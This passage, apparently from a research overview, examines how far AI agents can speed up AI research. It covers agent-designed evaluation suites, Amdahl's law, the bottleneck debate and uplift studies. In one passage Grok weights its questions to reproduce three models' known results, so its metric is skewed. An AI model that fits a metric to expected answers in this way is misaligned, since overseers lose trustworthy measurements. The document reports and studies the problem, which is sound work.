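The benchmarks sometimes disagree with one another, so no suite could exceed 91% pairwise agreement. The low Scores are also partly due to the benchmarks. Two of the coding benchmarks have six models in common, and the average mark for those models is below 1% on one and 88% on the other, so no single coding mark can match both. Pairwise agreement is therefore easier to interpret. On that measure, the best agents were about halfway between guessing and the 91% ceiling, or slightly better.

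The last row of the table is a baseline of 120 questions. People chose the sources and how many questions to take from each, and a program picked the questions at random. When Zhang and colleagues compared the suites on the same 12 models, seven of the eight agents beat this baseline on Score but only four beat it on pairwise agreement. Each agent built only one suite, so some of the differences between agents may be luck.

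The agents found and fixed some of their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra noticed that one of its graders required a statistic the question didn't ask for, and corrected the question. Other mistakes remained, such as a DeepSeek V4 Pro question that asked for a letter count but also gave the answer. In eight of Astra's spreadsheet tasks, nearly half the responses hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Those tasks made the suite agree better with the benchmarks, but they partly measured whether a model could finish within the limit.

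Grok's suite had a less obvious fault. Its questions were useful, but Grok gave most of them little weight because it had searched for weights that reproduced the known results of just three models. Six of the twenty questions on professional work carried 94% of the marks for that area. When Zhang and colleagues weighted every question equally, the suite's overall Score rose from 22 to 37 on the 12 models, with almost no change in pairwise agreement.

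Designing a metric for alignment would be harder than this task. The agents had established benchmarks to copy and real scores to check against, while an agent asked to measure a new kind of deception might have neither.

### How a flawed metric spreads

A mistaken metric misleads the people who rely on it, as a mistaken paper does, but it also determines which methods survive. Bowkis and colleagues therefore warn that its flaws would spread to all the research that agents optimise against it. Suppose agents used Grok's questions on professional work to improve new models. Three leading models already get full marks on them, so the questions couldn't measure further progress, and a change that made a model worse at everything outside the six main questions would barely lower its score. Ten projects that used the suite might all report success, but their results would share a flaw, like those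 of the ten studies in the earlier example.

Metrics that people design can spread flaws in the same way. Chen and colleagues present their work on ten measurable alignment failures as safer to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. But their instruction-following test, which checked for damage to the model's other abilities, had only 200 prompts, so it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning method lowered the model's score on this test for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

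Each drop in score was small enough to be noise, so all ten methods passed. But noise alone should have raised some of the scores too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. They could see the pattern because they reported the underlying scores. An agent that received only a "pass" would have had no reason to look for it.

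People could catch some flaws in agent-made metrics by reading the questions, as with the letter count. They could also compare suites from several agents, although this would not reveal mistakes that all the agents share. *EvalResearchBench* also checked the suites against hidden benchmarks. Fable 5.1's suite had the best Score on the benchmarks its designer could see, but was only fourth on the hidden ones. Researchers would have no such trusted benchmark for checking a metric of whether a future model is scheming.

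## How far open-ended work limits the pace of research

If people cannot check whether agents do the open-ended parts of research well, they may have to do those parts themselves. That work could then limit the pace of research as a whole, however quickly agents do everything else. How much it slows research depends on how much of the work is open-ended and on whether progress on measurable problems can make up for slow progress on the rest.

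### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s and leave the rest unchanged. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do half of the work 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If they do 90% of it at that speed, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. In the first case, even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speed-up above 2. Raising the automated share from 50% to 60% would help more, giving a speed-up of about 2.5.

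The value of p for AI research is hard to estimate. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Coding and debugging often took much longer, and the interviewees expected AI to automate them sooner.

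A step that takes a small share of a project's time can become the main limit on how fast the project runs. If planning takes 5% of the time and agents do everything else 100 times as fast, the whole project goes about 17 times as fast, and planning takes up 84% of the new total time.

Agents could take over the planning too, even if they did it worse. If they chose a promising direction half as often as people but worked 100 times as fast, they would still produce 50 successes in the time that one used to take. Anthropic's suggestion that many cheap attempts can make up for a lack of research taste relies on this arithmetic, which assumes that recognising a success takes almost no human time. If people also had to spend 5% of the original project's time judging each result, the speed-up would be 8.4 with agents choosing the directions and 9.2 with people choosing them. Handing over the choice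 would then no longer speed up research, and each success would take twice as much computing.

### Can measurable gains stand in for insight?

Researchers can often replace some open-ended thinking with measurable work. For example, a team that lacks a good theory of how to train a model may get a similar improvement by testing thousands of settings. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this substitution, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, however much measurable progress is made.

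Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Kwa (2026), in a note for the evaluation group METR, gives a formula for the speed-up when people divide their time between the two kinds of work as productively as possible. In the notation used above, it is

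speed-up = [p · s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^p. The table shows the results when agents do their share 100 times as fast.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up if p = 0.5 | Speed-up if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 90 |

If σ is below 1, the speed-up still has a ceiling, however fast the agents become. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that ceiling is 4. If σ is 1 or above, the speed-up has no ceiling. Two people who agree that half of AI research is open-ended could therefore expect a speed-up of 2 or of 50, depending on how far they think hill-climbing can replace insight.

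Kwa uses Anthropic's code output to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and a researcher's other work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If their other work were a strict bottleneck, they could use at most twice as much code, so an eightfold increase suggests that some substitution is possible. For values of σ from 0.5 to 2, the same increase implies that a researcher's total output rose 2.75- to 2.91-fold, even if AI helped only with coding.

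The estimate holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. Agents may write longer programs to do the same job, and researchers may use them to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as redoing a project's whole statistical method as a single sanity check. After allowing for these effects, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

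Coding is also not the same as benchmarkable work, since an engineer may write code for an experiment whose result nobody knows how to interpret, and a task without code may have a clear right answer. Kwa's calculation is some evidence against a strict bottleneck between coding and everything else, but the elasticity between measurable and open-ended research is still unknown and probably differs between problems. For example, more speed records would do little to explain emergent misalignment, but a company that only wanted a cheaper model might not need that explanation.

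Faster researchers don't speed up AI development by the same factor either, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up in research and development is the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, researchers who worked nine times as fast would make development about 3.3 times as fast.

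### The bottleneck dispute

Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors expect open-ended work to limit the pace of research a great deal. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they predict quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing AI systems faster and cheaper. But they don't think these gains will lead to explosive progress or to broad recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. They argue from Amdahl's law that if many bottlenecks remain, making some parts of research a hundred times faster would do little to speed up the whole.

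They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because other obstacles come first. For instance, few people saw that good training environments mattered for reinforcement learning until such environments helped get models to reason for longer. This is a reasonable warning against extrapolating from early gains, but it gives no reason to think that a hidden bottleneck would be hard to remove.

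The agents' failures in the shadow evaluations show that open-ended research is difficult for them, but not that companies need much of it to build better models. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this gap in their argument, writing that it remains to be seen whether such work is on the critical path to recursive self-improvement.

The opposing view is that hill-climbing on well-chosen targets may be enough for most of AI development. Companies already judge their models largely by benchmarks, and a few people could supply the remaining insight if agents did everything else. The strongest support for this view comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and staff. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR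 estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with no lasting change in pace.

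The estimate also comes from an index of benchmark results. The index is a fair test of whether Anthropic is getting better at what benchmarks measure, and people's open-ended work evidently didn't prevent a twofold speed-up there. But it would hardly reflect slower progress in areas without benchmarks, such as understanding why a model behaves as it does.

A doubling also fits both sides' predictions. Under Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of S means that the part agents don't help with was at most 1/S of the original work. The pace could therefore double even if half of the work is a strict bottleneck, though it could then rise no further. If the pace reached five times its earlier level without a large increase in computing, the bottleneck would have to be at most a fifth of the original work, or measurable gains would have to be substituting for some of it. Mowshowitz expects the acceleration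 to continue and considers full recursive self-improvement possible in 2027.

Both sides can find support in METR's tests of the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

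*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, based on the time a person would need, and also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If that trend continues, the share of research that needs people will shrink, and a calculation with a fixed p will be too pessimistic.

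AI could also speed up research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its February 2026 risk report. With p = 0.9, people would still do a tenth of the work, but research could go nine times as fast.

### Measured speed-ups

The cleanest measurement comes from METR's pilot experiment of November 2026, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) as much as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

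The task had a metric, the script's running time, and METR needed one to find when one group caught up with the other. The result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped compared with having no AI. It also applies only to tasks like this one. If half of a project consisted of such tasks and the newer model made no difference to the other half, the whole project would go about 1.3 times as fast.

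OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of the company's second report on its own research, published in November 2026. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

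A simple calculation connects these success rates to speed-ups. Suppose people do only two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents succeed at 46% of them. If people spend no time on the tasks where agents succeed and do the rest entirely themselves, they would work 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as fast as without agents. If they also had to check every attempt, and checking took a fifth as long as doing the task, the speed-up would fall to about 1.35. Checking time matters most for open-ended tasks, where a person may need almost as long to judge an answer as to produce one.

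The figures don't isolate open-ended work, because some of the tasks had a clear test of success and others probably did not. A metric makes work easier to automate, but a measurable task can still be too hard for agents. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though a program can test and time that code.

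OpenAI also counts lines of code, experiments and the use of agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent $23,000 a day on coding agents. Spending indicates how much researchers rely on agents, but doesn't measure how much they learn from them. In its September report, OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

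In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview a few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

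The two accounts may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the work that keeps progress at its usual rate while new improvements get harder to find, or its effect could have grown after the period the October report covered. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. Both accounts concern the company's overall progress, which depends on both measurable and open-ended work, so neither shows how much AI helps with each kind.

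### Why uplift is hard to measure

Researchers call the difference AI makes to people's work "uplift". They usually measure it with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

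A single trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data, assuming that results would vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Repeated trials could then plausibly give effects anywhere from −55% to +193%, which includes both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but judged the results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline, so the trial probably underestimated AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it unclear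 how much time to count towards each task.

Surveys avoid these difficulties but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) asked about speed separately, because someone may finish tasks much faster without producing much more that their team cares about. Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to treat all such answers with caution.

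AI also changes which tasks people choose, so METR separates uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using an agent to build an elaborate chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The uplift on that task is 20x, but the chart may add almost nothing to the project's value if the researcher would never have made it without AI.

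### What a study of open-ended work would need

The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing each new model would cost about $10,000, using 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average and are preferably easy to verify. A study of open-ended research could keep the random assignment but would have to replace the score, the short deadline and the fixed list of tasks.

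Comparing two models, as METR did, would solve part of the recruitment problem, since nobody would have to work without AI. It would also make fair grading easier, because graders would not know which model each participant had used and so could not favour one group, even unconsciously.

Without a running time to compare, expert graders would have to judge the research itself. Participants could submit their best current answer every week, and the graders could compare the answers without knowing who wrote each one or when. If answers from the third week with the newer model were as good as answers from the sixth week with the older one, the newer model would have doubled the pace. This would only work if the graders could reliably tell which answer was better, so the study would need to assign several graders to each answer and report how often they disagreed.

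It would also need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them, at the usual 5% significance level. If each person worked for 100 hours at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, pay alone would cost about $1.9 million. If half of the variation in grades came from disagreement between graders, detecting the same difference in true quality would take twice as many people. All the participants would have to work on comparable questions, and a result from one question might not hold for another.

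A study that gives every participant the same question leaves out the choice of question, which may be where open-ended work limits progress most. Researchers could instead give teams a broad subject and a few months, let them choose their own questions, and have experts compare the value of what they learned. In 2024, Owen similarly proposed measuring the effect of AI on small research projects as a whole. Letting teams choose would include the effects of AI on their choices, good or bad, but far fewer teams could take part. Some of the value would also appear only when other people tried to build on the results, so the experts would have to reassess the projects after a year or more, when the models in the study would be out of date.
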